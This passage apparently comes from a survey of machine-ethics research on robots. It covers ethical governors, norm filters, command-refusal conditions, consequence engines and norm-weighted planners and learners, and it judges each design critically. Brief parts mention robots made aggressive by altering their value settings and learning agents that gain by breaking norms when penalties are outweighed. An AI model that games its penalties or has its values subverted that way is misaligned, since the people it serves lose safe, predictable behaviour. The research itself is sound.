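*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes guns that lock themselves when firing would be wrong. The main rule forbids preventing another person from achieving their goals, which killing does permanently, unless the doctrine of double effect allows it. In one simulation, the software proved in less than a second that it had to lock an attacker's gun. In another, it took 3 seconds to prove that a police officer could shoot the attacker. If the gun stays locked until the proof is complete, the officer has to wait 3 seconds during an attack. If it starts out unlocked, the attacker may have time to fire. The rule is also much too broad, because locking the gun prevents the attacker from achieving a goal, and a care robot that refuses a patient a tablet prevents the patient from achieving one.

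In the same year, the group considered cases where a robot's sources disagree, which the earlier examples had assumed would not happen. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes soldiers who must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that somebody is both inside and not inside. A wall-penetrating radar finds two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a quick repair, the low-altitude drone looks through a window and identifies the people as civilians with a car engine. An adjudicator program then concludes that the doctrine of double effect does not permit the attack.

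The program reaches the right conclusion, but its method is worrying. Roughly, it rates a claim as more reasonable than its denial if more of its sources support the claim. Two of the three final reports count against the attack, but one is from a drone that classified the building as empty and the other from a drone that detected two civilians there, so at least one of the drones is wrong. By the same method, two mistaken reports of terrorists could outvote one correct report of civilians. Bringsjord and colleagues stress that their approach examines the structure of each argument, but in this example the program decides by counting sources.

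They also assess their progress on a four-step plan: choose an ethical theory, automate the reasoning, build it into a robot's operating system, and install that system in a physical robot. In this case study, they count only the first step as complete. They respond to the objection that their method leaves perception unsolved by saying they hope to combine it with other people's work on perception. They describe human-level perception in robots as close to science fiction, a justification that was stronger in 2021 than it is now.

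The group continued to work on the plain-English explanations that the original method called for. The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022) includes a paper by Giancola and Bringsjord on turning proofs in such logics into natural language, dated August of that year, 16 years after the original method. In 2024, the group returned to conflicting arguments in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*.

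### HERA: checking several principles at once

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) does not search for proofs. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented it in *The HERA Approach to Morally Competent Robots* (2017). It includes a version of the doctrine of double effect that Bentzen had published a year earlier. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that this version did not yet have an implementation.

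The designer describes a situation with a causal model, which lists actions and consequences as yes-or-no variables and gives an equation for each consequence that shows what it depends on. The designer also assigns each consequence a value and records which ones the agent intends. HERA then checks the action against several moral principles and reports whether each one permits it. Because the model is finite, every check finishes and settles the question. However, HERA can't express general rules, such as one that covers every patient and every medicine.

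The switch scenario needs one variable for pulling the switch and three for the deaths. The first two people die if the agent doesn't pull, and the third dies if the agent does. If each death counts as −1 and each survival as +1, pulling totals +1 and not pulling totals −1, so a utilitarian principle requires the agent to pull. A principle of doing no harm forbids pulling, because the third person would otherwise have lived. The doctrine of double effect permits it, provided that the agent intends only to save the two. HERA checks whether the third person's death is a means of saving them by setting the variable for that death to "no" while leaving the action in place. The two people still survive, so the death is not a means.

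This test treats the painkiller correctly, because HERA can switch off the drowsiness and leave the patient in the model. In the push scenario, however, the result depends heavily on how the designer builds the model. If the equation makes the trolley stop because the man dies, his death is a means and the doctrine forbids the push. But the trolley actually stops because his body is on the track. If the designer adds a variable for the body and makes both the death and the stop depend on it, the two people survive even when HERA switches the death off, so the death is a side effect and the doctrine permits the push. The Rensselaer test forbids the push, which is the usual verdict, because it removes the whole man, but it forbids the painkiller for the same reason.

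HERA doesn't choose between the principles, so the overseers have to decide which one governs the robot. A robot that only discusses dilemmas can use them all. In *Discussions About Lying With an Ethical Reasoning Robot* (2017), Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen had people discuss with such a robot, Immanuel, whether a particular lie was permissible. Immanuel first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever the person thought and asked for reasons. People who leaned towards utilitarian judgements were initially more certain of their view than those who leaned towards fixed duties, but the difference disappeared by the end. Both groups produced arguments for and against the lie, so a person's general outlook was a poor guide to which verdict they would accept from the robot.

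## Filters that veto or replace a controller's actions

The Rensselaer group's method puts a theorem prover at the centre of the robot's decisions. Engineers who already have a working controller can instead add a filter that vetoes or replaces proposed actions before they reach the motors. The controller need not contain any norms, so engineers can replace it without changing the rules. But a filter can only check the actions the controller proposes. If a care robot's controller never proposes bringing the evening tablets, the robot neglects a duty and the filter has no action to block.

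### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known filter is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed drones. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work, which began in 2006, and Arkin (2009) reported its completion in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*.

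The norms come from the laws of war, which supply prohibitions such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and from the rules of engagement, which supply both prohibitions and obligations. Rules of engagement are a military's orders about when its forces may use weapons. The program stores each norm as a record with a type, an origin, a description in English, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner 2016, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*). The condition for the ban on attacking cultural property, for example, is that the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

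These conditions contain no deontic operator. "Prohibition" is a label in the record, and the program's procedure determines what follows from it. Arkin and colleagues considered ordinary predicate logic sufficient because the laws of war state fairly clearly which actions they require or forbid. They thought deontic logic would be better suited to healthcare, where a robot has to reason more deeply about its duties.

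Three things enter the governor: the action the controller proposes, what the sensors report about the target, and information about the mission, such as a map of the zones where attacks are allowed. One module turns all this into logical statements and renews them in every cycle. A logic interpreter then compares the statements with the active norms. The robot may fire only if it passes five tests:

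1. There is a military need, and a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation requires an attack.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians within a limit.

The program checks prohibitions before obligations, so an order to attack can never override a law against attacking, and the two cannot produce a contradiction. The fourth test is stricter than permission in deontic logic because the robot holds fire whenever an attack is allowed but not required. This rule is sensible for a weapon, but a care robot that followed it would never offer anyone a drink unless a norm required it.

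For the fifth test, the program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for release points from which it would hit the target without breaking a prohibition. It keeps the point with the lowest expected harm. If that harm exceeds a limit, the program tries a less destructive weapon, and if no weapon qualifies, the robot holds fire. The limit depends on the target's military importance, which a human rates from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no civilian harm, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. The values in the prototype were hypothetical.

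### The simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulation software for robot missions. The simulated drone's controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so the governor had a proposed attack to check each time.

In one mission, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the third test fails. The governor blocks the attack and reports the relevant norm to the planning software, so the human commander learns the reason.

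In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out every attack, and a rule of engagement requires the drone to attack convoys. The governor rejects release points from which the bomb would damage either building and finds one that spares both. The people in the taxi might still die, but the governor approves the attack because a number entered in the table before takeoff allows limited civilian harm for a target of this importance.

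In both missions, the simulation identifies the target for the program. The tests show that the program applies its norms correctly to the facts it receives, but they do not test whether a real drone could obtain those facts.

A second component, the ethical adaptor, compares the actual harm to civilians after an attack with the governor's estimate. If the actual harm is much greater, the adaptor raises a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they add that the robot has no inner feeling of guilt. The number can only go up during a mission. As it rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, until people have reviewed what happened. An operator may be able to override these restrictions by explicitly taking responsibility.

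In the demonstration, a bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building, although the governor had predicted no such harm. The two deaths add 2 points, underestimating casualties adds 50, and underestimating damage adds 25. The program then multiplies the total by a factor between 0 and 1, here 0.75, which shrinks as the mission becomes more important. Arkin and colleagues describe the weights as arbitrary placeholders, but the factor is a deliberate part of the design. The same two deaths therefore restrict a robot less on a more important mission, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of preventing such harm from happening again.

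### Objections to the governor

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) calls the governor a "back-end system" that leaves the difficult part to perception software nobody has built. By itself, he argues, it cannot distinguish a baby from a wounded soldier. Arkin and colleagues conceded that identifying targets accurately enough was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to overtake humans eventually, thanks to faster processing, a broader range of sensors and data from many vantage points.

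Sharkey's other point concerns the meaning of "civilian", and more data would not answer it. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the term to common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Neither gives a programmer a condition to code. A learned classifier does not need a written definition, but it needs examples on which people agree, and in an insurgency they often disagree about who is a combatant. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow also criticises the idea that "ethical robots" would make up for machines' limited ability to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

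Arkin responds by restricting the robots' missions. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that nobody could capture all the laws of war in a program, and that his group encoded only those relevant to narrow tasks such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would use such robots in high-intensity wars between states, not in counter-insurgency. This meets much of the objection if commanders respect the limits. The funeral mission falls outside them, however, because it is a counter-insurgency mission, loosely based on a real incident involving Taliban fighters in Afghanistan.

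Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least harm, and the US military already had software for it. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies attacking at all, which Sharkey regards as a judgement for an accountable commander. The governor solves the easy problem by searching over weapons and release points. People settle the hard one when they rate the target and fill in the table. This keeps the judgement with humans, as Sharkey wants, but they make it before they know about the taxi.

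Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that the law loses some of its power to deter if it is hard to hold anyone responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan had already built a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission, described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). The governor's first test also requires that someone has accepted responsibility, so there is always a name on record. Sharkey would reply that it may be the wrong name, since the fault could lie with the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who decided to deploy the robot.

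Some of Sharkey's criticism concerns only the word "ethical". He imagines a care-home owner who saves money by letting residents freeze until a court makes him install a thermostat with a fixed safe setting. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, and Sharkey thinks the governor shouldn't be called ethical either. He is right that such language can mislead military planners, but renaming the governor would not change what it blocks. The prototype also has a modest inference engine, although Sharkey claims it has none, but this engine cannot supply the common sense that a novel situation demands.

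Arkin never presented the governor as ready for use. In his 2007 design report, he described his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). He told Weng that the system was a proof of concept, not meant for deployment. He told the journalist Hyman that he got little or no feedback after he handed in the project.

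### When doing nothing is also wrong

The governor can always fall back on doing nothing, because Arkin and colleagues count the "null response" as permissible in every case. This is usually right for a drone about to fire. But inaction is not a safe default for a care robot, because withholding a tablet can harm a patient just as giving the wrong one can.

Arkin's group faced this problem when it adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. Some patients lose movement in their facial muscles, so their carers can no longer read their expressions, and the relationship may suffer. The "intervening" governor that Arkin described to Weng monitors both patient and carer and steps in if, for example, one starts to shout or leaves the room. Its rules come from guides to occupational therapy. The group also modelled the carer's empathy and the patient's shame and embarrassment, to keep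 all three within acceptable bounds.

This version responds to what people do rather than to actions the robot's controller proposes, so it can make the robot act, whereas the military version could only stop it. It also has to infer embarrassment in patients whose faces barely move. In early 2017 the group was testing the system with people aged 50 or over, but not yet with patients.

### The action manager in DIARC

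Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University added a filter to DIARC that searches for an alternative action before giving up. Scheutz and Malle describe two extensions to DIARC's action manager, which carries out scripts, or sequences of actions that lead to a goal.

The first gives each script a list of impermissible actions when the script starts, so the list can vary with the context. The action manager then works through the script as follows:

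1. It checks whether the next action is on the list. If not, the robot performs it.
2. If the action is on the list, the manager searches for a permissible alternative, and may ask the task planner for a whole new plan.
3. If there is no alternative, the manager consults a moral reasoner, provided the robot has one. The reasoner can recommend an override, for example because leaving the action undone would be morally worse.
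4. Without an override, the script fails.

Suppose a script for relieving pain includes giving a tablet, and that action is on the list because the supervisor has not agreed to it. The robot may move the patient into a more comfortable position instead. If that is impossible, the moral reasoner decides whether this is one of the rare cases where the robot should give the tablet anyway. An override leaves the action on the list, so the robot has to justify it again next time. The manager also records when it looked for alternatives and when the reasoner proposed an override, for the supervisor to examine afterwards.

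The moral reasoner runs only if the search finds no permissible alternative, so a poor alternative can prevent an override. If the new position barely helps and the patient stays in severe pain, the manager has still found a permissible action, and the procedure never compares her pain with the missing permission. A designer could avoid this by accepting only alternatives that achieve the goal to some minimum degree.

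A list of actions is also easy to get around. The order to go straight in Briggs's soda-can example would pass, because going straight is harmless in itself. The second extension therefore adds a list of impermissible states. Designers often find these easier to write, since many different actions and omissions can lead to a single state such as "the patient is dehydrated".

Checking states is much harder, because a planned state may imply a forbidden one without being on the list itself. For example, "the robot is one metre further forward" implies "the red tower has fallen" only in combination with facts about where the tower stands and what happens when a robot hits it. The action manager needs a theorem prover to make this inference. If the plan is harmless, there is no proof to find, and the prover, like the one for the Rensselaer calculus, may run forever.

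A time limit makes the robot act, but somebody has to decide whether an unfinished search counts as permission or a ban. If it counts as permission, the robot will sometimes miss a violation whose proof is long, while a ban will make it refuse many harmless plans. Scheutz and Malle saw no clear way to set the limit and pointed to research on approximate checks. A finite model like HERA's would avoid the problem, but the robot might overlook consequences that the model leaves out. Scheutz and Malle presented the two extensions as first steps and reported no trials.

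### A robot that refuses commands

A robot can also apply the check earlier, to the instructions people give it. In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Scheutz described a robot that accepts a spoken command only if five conditions hold. The right-hand column gives an example of each condition for an order to give a patient a tablet.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot knows how to carry out the command | It has a script for handing over a tablet |
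| It is physically able to do so | Its gripper works and the tablet is within reach |
| It can do so now, given its other goals | It is not busy steadying another patient |
| Its social role obliges it to obey this person on this matter | The person is a nurse, and not a visitor |
| The action violates no norm | The supervisor has agreed |

When the robot refuses an order, it says which condition failed. This is more useful than refusing without a reason. A nurse who hears that the tablet is out of reach can move it, and a visitor who hears that he lacks authority knows that repeating the order won't help.

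Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated small humanoid robots that could refuse commands. When a person told a robot on a table to walk forward, it refused because it would have fallen off the edge. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked. Another robot refused to walk into an obstacle. When the person told it to switch off its obstacle detection, it replied that he was not authorised to give that order.

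A robot that could not accept new information, such as the promise to catch it, would be exasperating to work with. But this robot accepted the promise with no way to check it, and the dishonest operator in Briggs's earlier paper got his tower knocked down in the same way. The authority condition offers some protection if it also covers statements, so that only certain people can tell the robot that a safeguard is unnecessary.

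In the survey that Arkin's group completed in 2007, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous military robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The respondents were mostly young, educated and positive about robots, and only 11 per cent were women, so the figure is a poor guide to general opinion. Scheutz mentions experiments with Briggs on whether people accept a robot that points out their moral transgressions and declines to take part.

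### Winfield's consequence engine

All these filters compare an action or its result with a list of norms. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, tried simulation instead. His consequence engine models the robot, the people near it and their surroundings. It simulates each action the robot could take next and scores how much harm would come to the robot and to anyone else. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is safest for people, even at some risk to itself.

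Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested the engine in 2014 on e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of a coffee mug. One robot had the engine, while others stood in for people and moved towards a "hole" in the floor without detecting it. When one of them was in danger, the robot with the engine reliably left its own route and blocked the other's path, making it turn aside.

The rescuer often failed when two robots were in danger. In 14 of 33 runs, it took so long to settle on one of them that both fell in. In most of the others it saved one, and occasionally it saved both. The engine kept repeating its simulations and choosing the best action afresh, with nothing to make it favour its previous choice. When the two rescues scored almost the same, a small movement could reverse their order, so the robot turned towards one and then the other, even though every score was correct.

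An engineer can add a small bonus for the robot's current choice, so that it changes course only if the other rescue becomes clearly better. If the bonus were too large, the robot would keep chasing another robot it can no longer reach. The bonus works when two claims to rescue are equal, but it doesn't determine whom to save when they differ.

In a later version, Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst moved the simulation into a separate "ethical layer" that works alongside an existing controller. The layer generates possible actions, predicts and evaluates their outcomes, and directs the controller to prefer or avoid particular actions. They tested it on Nao humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a person heading towards danger. They also showed that such a robot is easy to misuse. By changing how the layer values outcomes, they made a helpful robot competitive or aggressive, while its ability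 to predict what would happen to people stayed the same.

In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield argues that his robot is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it models the consequences of its actions and applies rules to choose among them. He concedes that it cannot depart from the harm-minimisation rules in its code or justify a decision afterwards, and calls it an "ethical zombie". He also reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, and that one can say so without claiming that it chooses the right action all things considered.

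It is more doubtful that the engine has a formal norm system. It always applies the norm that people's safety comes before the robot's own, but that norm is part of the code that ranks the scores. The robot has no set of norms to reason from, so adding a norm about consent would mean rewriting the evaluation. The engine comes closer to a norm system when its designers write the rules separately, in a language with exact semantics, as Winfield and two colleagues did in a version for model checking.

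If the robot's model lists a painkiller as harmless, the engine's simulation predicts less pain and no injury, so giving the tablet scores best whether or not the supervisor has agreed. A norm-based filter applying the medication rule would block the tablet without the supervisor's agreement. Designers can make the engine follow the rule by giving a low score to any outcome in which the patient has received an unauthorised tablet. They then have to decide how large the penalty for a missing permission should be compared with the penalty for an hour of pain.

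Scheutz describes a similar problem with robots that add moral and ordinary costs together. A robot finds a severely wounded person and can carry him to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying him uses a lot of energy, the total may favour waiting, though no amount of energy should be weighed against his life. Winfield's rule avoids this mistake because the robot considers its own interests only when people are equally safe. But the rule doesn't specify how to compare one person's safety with another's.

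### A learned governor for a robot arm

Fixed rules cover only what their designers anticipated, and some recent work therefore gives the judgement to a language model. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, present a filter for robot arms. A written description of the task enters a small language model, DistilBERT, which they trained on the ETHICS dataset of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The model returns the probability that the task is unsafe, and the governor turns it into a risk score:

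R = 0.6 × (probability of "unsafe") + 0.2 × (1 − the larger of the two probabilities) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities)

The arm carries out the task if R is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a preset safe pose. The second term is meant to make the governor more cautious when the model's uncertainty is high, and the third measures how far apart the two probabilities are.

With only two classes, though, neither term adds any information. The probabilities sum to 1, so the score depends only on the probability of "unsafe" and rises with it. If the program uses the sample variance, which fits the reported range of scores, R is 0.1 when the model is certain that the task is safe, 0.4 when it is evenly divided and 0.7 when it is certain that the task is unsafe. A threshold of 0.4 on R would then give the same verdicts as a threshold of 50 per cent on the probability of "unsafe",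 and every other threshold on R also has an equivalent threshold on that probability.

That comparison is the only rule in the published algorithm. The algorithm has no formula that states an obligation and no step that infers anything from one, although the paper claims to provide symbolic reasoning about obligations and formal conditions for compliance. The algorithm cannot report which norm a task would violate, and it does not meet this field's minimum conditions for a formal norm system.

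The classifier's test results were modest. It judged 2,039 of 2,782 items correctly, or 73 per cent. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable items, about a third, and flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, about a fifth. The governor is therefore not the conservative safety filter that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe, since a conservative filter would block more harmless tasks in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold would make it more conservative. They also acknowledge overfitting. The error measure fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training data but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on new data.

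They also give no figure for latency, the delay the check adds to each decision, although they call the governor real-time and low-latency. A model as small as DistilBERT usually takes only a fraction of a second to process a short text, so the claim is plausible. They tested the governor on simulated task descriptions and list large-scale trials on real robots as future work.

Such trials would have to account for the filter's reliance on a text description, since it cannot observe the scene. "Hand over the knife" gets the same score whether a cook or a toddler is reaching for it, unless another component adds the toddler to the description. The safe pose raises the same question as Arkin's null response, because an arm supporting a patient cannot safely let go and fold away.

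## Planning and learning under norms that can conflict

A filter that judges one action at a time may let a care robot drain its battery on permitted errands, leaving it unable to bring the evening medication. A planner can apply the norms to a whole course of action. If no course satisfies every norm, it can look for the one that breaks the less important norms for the shortest time.

### Norms inside a Markov decision process

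Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University designed a planner of this kind in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has four norms, each a formula in linear temporal logic with a weight.

| Norm | What the formula requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | All rooms are always clean | 1 |
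| Social norm | The robot does not talk to a person until that person has stopped talking | 5 |
| Safety norm | The robot is never damaged | 200 |
| Moral norm | No person is ever injured | 40,000 |

The formulas contain no operator for "ought", because the planner treats every norm on the list as an obligation. (The social norm uses the ordinary, strong "until". A person who talked for ever would therefore put the robot in breach even if it kept silent.)

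The planner works in five steps:

1. It translates each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads which facts are true at each moment and changes its own state accordingly. The automaton's state records the history that matters to the norm, such as whether the supervisor has given permission. The automaton also determines which infinite sequences of facts satisfy the formula.
2. It gives each automaton two options at every moment. If the robot keeps the norm, the automaton moves as usual. If the robot suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is and the robot pays the norm's weight.
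3. It combines the automata with the Markov decision process that describes the robot's world. A state of this product consists of a state of the world and a state of every automaton. An action consists of a physical action and a choice to keep or suspend each norm.
4. It finds the regions of the product in which the robot can stay for ever while satisfying every formula, apart from the moments it has paid to skip.
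5. It calculates the lowest expected cost of suspensions from every state, and the robot follows the policy that achieves it. Each step into the future counts for 1 per cent less than the one before.

Kasenberg and Scheutz added suspension because an older method maximized the probability of satisfying all the norms. When norms conflict, that probability is zero whatever the robot does, so the older method gives good and terrible policies the same score. Suspension also keeps a norm in force after the robot breaks it. If the automaton recorded an irreparable violation, the robot would have no reason to respect the norm afterwards, whereas a suspended automaton continues from the state it was in.

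Kasenberg and Scheutz ran four scenarios in simulation. In the simplest one, the robot has only the duty to clean, which it can never fully satisfy, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot cleans for as long as it can and then recharges, since a short suspension is cheaper than a flat battery and permanent dirt. The other three involve conflicts:

| Scenario | Options and their costs | Choice |
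|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass that would damage the robot and injure the person | Vacuum: 200. Leave it: at least 5,001 | Vacuum |
| Broken glass, with the person on the telephone in the other room | Warn the person and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200. Leave it without a warning: at least 5,001 | Interrupt the call |

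With the last choice, the robot warns the person and then leaves the glass on the floor for good. Because future violations are discounted, breaking a norm of weight 1 for ever adds up to a penalty of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the risk of interrupting the call adds 3.96. If the duty to clean had a weight of 2, the total penalty for warning would be 203.96 and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. A discount factor of 0.995 would have the same effect. This seemingly technical setting can therefore change what the robot does with the glass, and Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

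### The care robot's dilemma as a calculation

The same method applies to the care robot whose line to the supervisor is down. Suppose the line has a 10 per cent chance of coming back each minute, and that when it does, the robot gets permission and relieves the patient's pain at once. The norm against pain has a weight of 1 for each minute of pain, and the norm against giving a tablet without permission has a weight of 5.

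Let C be the expected cost of waiting. The robot pays 1 for the present minute. With a probability of 0.9, it is in the same position a minute later, and the discount reduces that later cost to 99 per cent:

C = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × C, so C = 1 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2

Giving the tablet now carries a penalty of 5, so the robot gives it. If the overseers raise the weight of the medication rule to 20, the robot waits. But if the line has only a 3 per cent chance of coming back each minute, waiting carries a penalty of about 25, and the robot gives the tablet even at the higher weight.

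The weight therefore represents roughly how many minutes of pain the patient should endure before the robot acts without permission, which is something a nurse can discuss. This is an advantage over weights that express only a vague sense of importance. But the overseers have to know a lot to set the weight, because the right value depends on the severity of the pain, the drug, and the unit of time in the model.

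Kasenberg and Scheutz note that their planner also needs to know the probability of every outcome in advance, and that people have to supply the formulas and weights. Its running time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, there are 16 combinations of keeping and suspending them for each physical action, and with 20 norms there are more than a million.

### Weights and strict rankings

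If a planner uses weights, enough minor drawbacks can outweigh a serious violation, as with Scheutz's robot that weighs energy against a wounded man's life. A strict, or lexicographic, ranking prevents this. The planner first minimizes violations of the highest-ranked norm and considers the next norm only to choose between plans that tie on the first.

Minimum-violation planning has used such rankings for cars. In 2013, Reyes Castro, Tumova and colleagues published a planner for a car that can reach its destination only by breaking a rule of the road, for example by leaving its lane to pass an obstacle. The planner measures how long each plan breaks each rule and compares the plans rank by rank. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that this work also allows an automaton to skip a step for a penalty, but assumes that actions have predictable results and that plans end.

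The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019 do not require a complete ranking of the rules. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a given course of events violates it. The designer states which rules take priority over which others, but may leave some pairs unranked. A designer can then put the safety of people above the rules of the road without having to decide whether comfort matters more than speed. However, the rulebook may leave two plans incomparable, and the car still has to choose one.

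Strict rankings have a serious weakness when outcomes are uncertain. If a robot must first minimize the probability of injury, it has to accept any damage, delay or mess to reduce that probability even by one in a million. A care robot that ranks permission above pain relief will wait forever if the line is never repaired, while one with the opposite ranking won't wait even a minute for permission.

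The vacuum robot's weights fall in between. Violating the duty to clean forever adds up to a penalty of 100, less than the 200 for one moment of damage. Endless damage adds up to 20,000, less than the 40,000 for one certain injury. So when outcomes are certain, the robot acts as if these three norms were strictly ranked. When injury is only a risk, the robot accepts up to a 1 in 200 chance of it to avoid one moment of damage to itself. That figure seems far too generous to the robot, but the overseers can calculate it beforehand and change it.

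### A supervisor for agents that learn

Planners like these need someone to write a model of the world. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually estimates the total reward each action will bring in each state. These estimates are called Q-values. Norms can affect such an agent during or after learning.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a component for the second purpose in 2021, the normative supervisor. It sits between a trained agent and its environment and works through the same cycle at every step:

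1. A labelling function turns the current state into facts, such as "a ghost is directly to the left".
2. The supervisor combines these facts with the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic. It adds the constraint that the agent can perform only one action at a time, so a duty to do one thing forbids all the others.
3. A theorem prover, SPINdle, derives what is obligatory and forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.
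5. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates and recommends the lesser evil.

The norm system can include constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, by Neufeld, gives a driving example. A car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if that is safe. The permission is an exception to the ban only because turning right counts as proceeding. "Safe" also needs a definition, such as keeping at least a metre from other objects. People make these links without noticing, but somebody has to write them down for a program to use them.

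The agents in the experiments played variants of the computer game Pac-Man, in which the player normally earns points by eating ghosts. "Vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghost, and "vegetarian" Pac-Man must not eat the blue one. The game is a reasonable first test because these norms forbid actions that it rewards, but it does not test perception, since the program reads the ghosts' positions directly from the game. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) reused this set-up but replaced the reasoner SPINdle with DLV. It trained the agent on 250 games and tested the supervisor on 1,000.

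A supervisor that checks one step at a time cannot detect that a permitted move will make a later violation unavoidable. Pac-Man may walk down a corridor without breaking any norm until the only moves left involve eating a ghost. The lesser-evil module then limits the damage, but an agent that had looked ahead would have taken another route. Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor during training. It uses the prover only to check whether the action the agent has just chosen is provably forbidden, and if it is, the agent receives a punishment.

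The agent learns two sets of Q-values, one for points in the game and one for violations. The 2022 experiments combined them either in a weighted sum or in a ranking that puts violations first. Both methods produced the same optimal policy on a small version of Pac-Man. The norms this time required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", which further norms defined, and the agent behaved like vegan Pac-Man. Neufeld also reports that the size of the punishment made no difference. This is expected for the ranking, since doubling every punishment leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

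*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023), a dissertation on both methods, concludes that they are effective but flawed and work best together. This seems right, because the learned policy can avoid situations in which every action breaks a norm, while the supervisor can stop a forbidden action that training failed to eliminate. The supervisor can also apply a new norm immediately, whereas a learned policy must be retrained.

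Neufeld prefers deontic logic to temporal logic because temporal logic suits simple safety constraints better than systems of norms with exceptions and definitions. A designer can translate such a system into temporal formulas by hand but may make mistakes. In Neufeld's view, Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner handles only one difficulty of normative reasoning, conflicts between weighted obligations. The two logics are more closely connected than this suggests, because Neufeld also provides a method for generating temporal formulas automatically from certain norm systems. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, explores the same connection but still describes the efficient use of defeasible deontic logic in learning agents as an open problem.

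### Restraining bolts

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, a method for adding rules to a learning agent from outside, named after the device used to control droids in the *Star Wars* films. The bolt has its own sensors, and its rules are formulas in a temporal logic for finite sequences. It translates the formulas into automata and gives the agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies one of them. The agent receives the states of the automata but doesn't need access to the facts the formulas describe. For example, an agent that controls only a robot's wheels could learn to follow a rule about who is in the room, as long as the bolt can detect the people.

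Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted the method to norms in 2024. Their bolts penalize violations instead of rewarding satisfied formulas, and the designer has to choose penalties large enough to outweigh the agent's other rewards. The same group later treated each norm as a separate objective, so that an algorithm could derive the weights from a ranking of the norms. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 work as a use of deontic logic to generate penalties for learned policies.

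Even with only one norm, a penalty can fail. If the agent can earn unlimited reward by breaking the norm, no finite penalty will deter it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives this as the main reason for keeping violations and rewards separate. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation also fails, because a second violation then brings no further penalty, and an agent with a negative reward would gain by breaking the norm.

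### Improving a policy within limits

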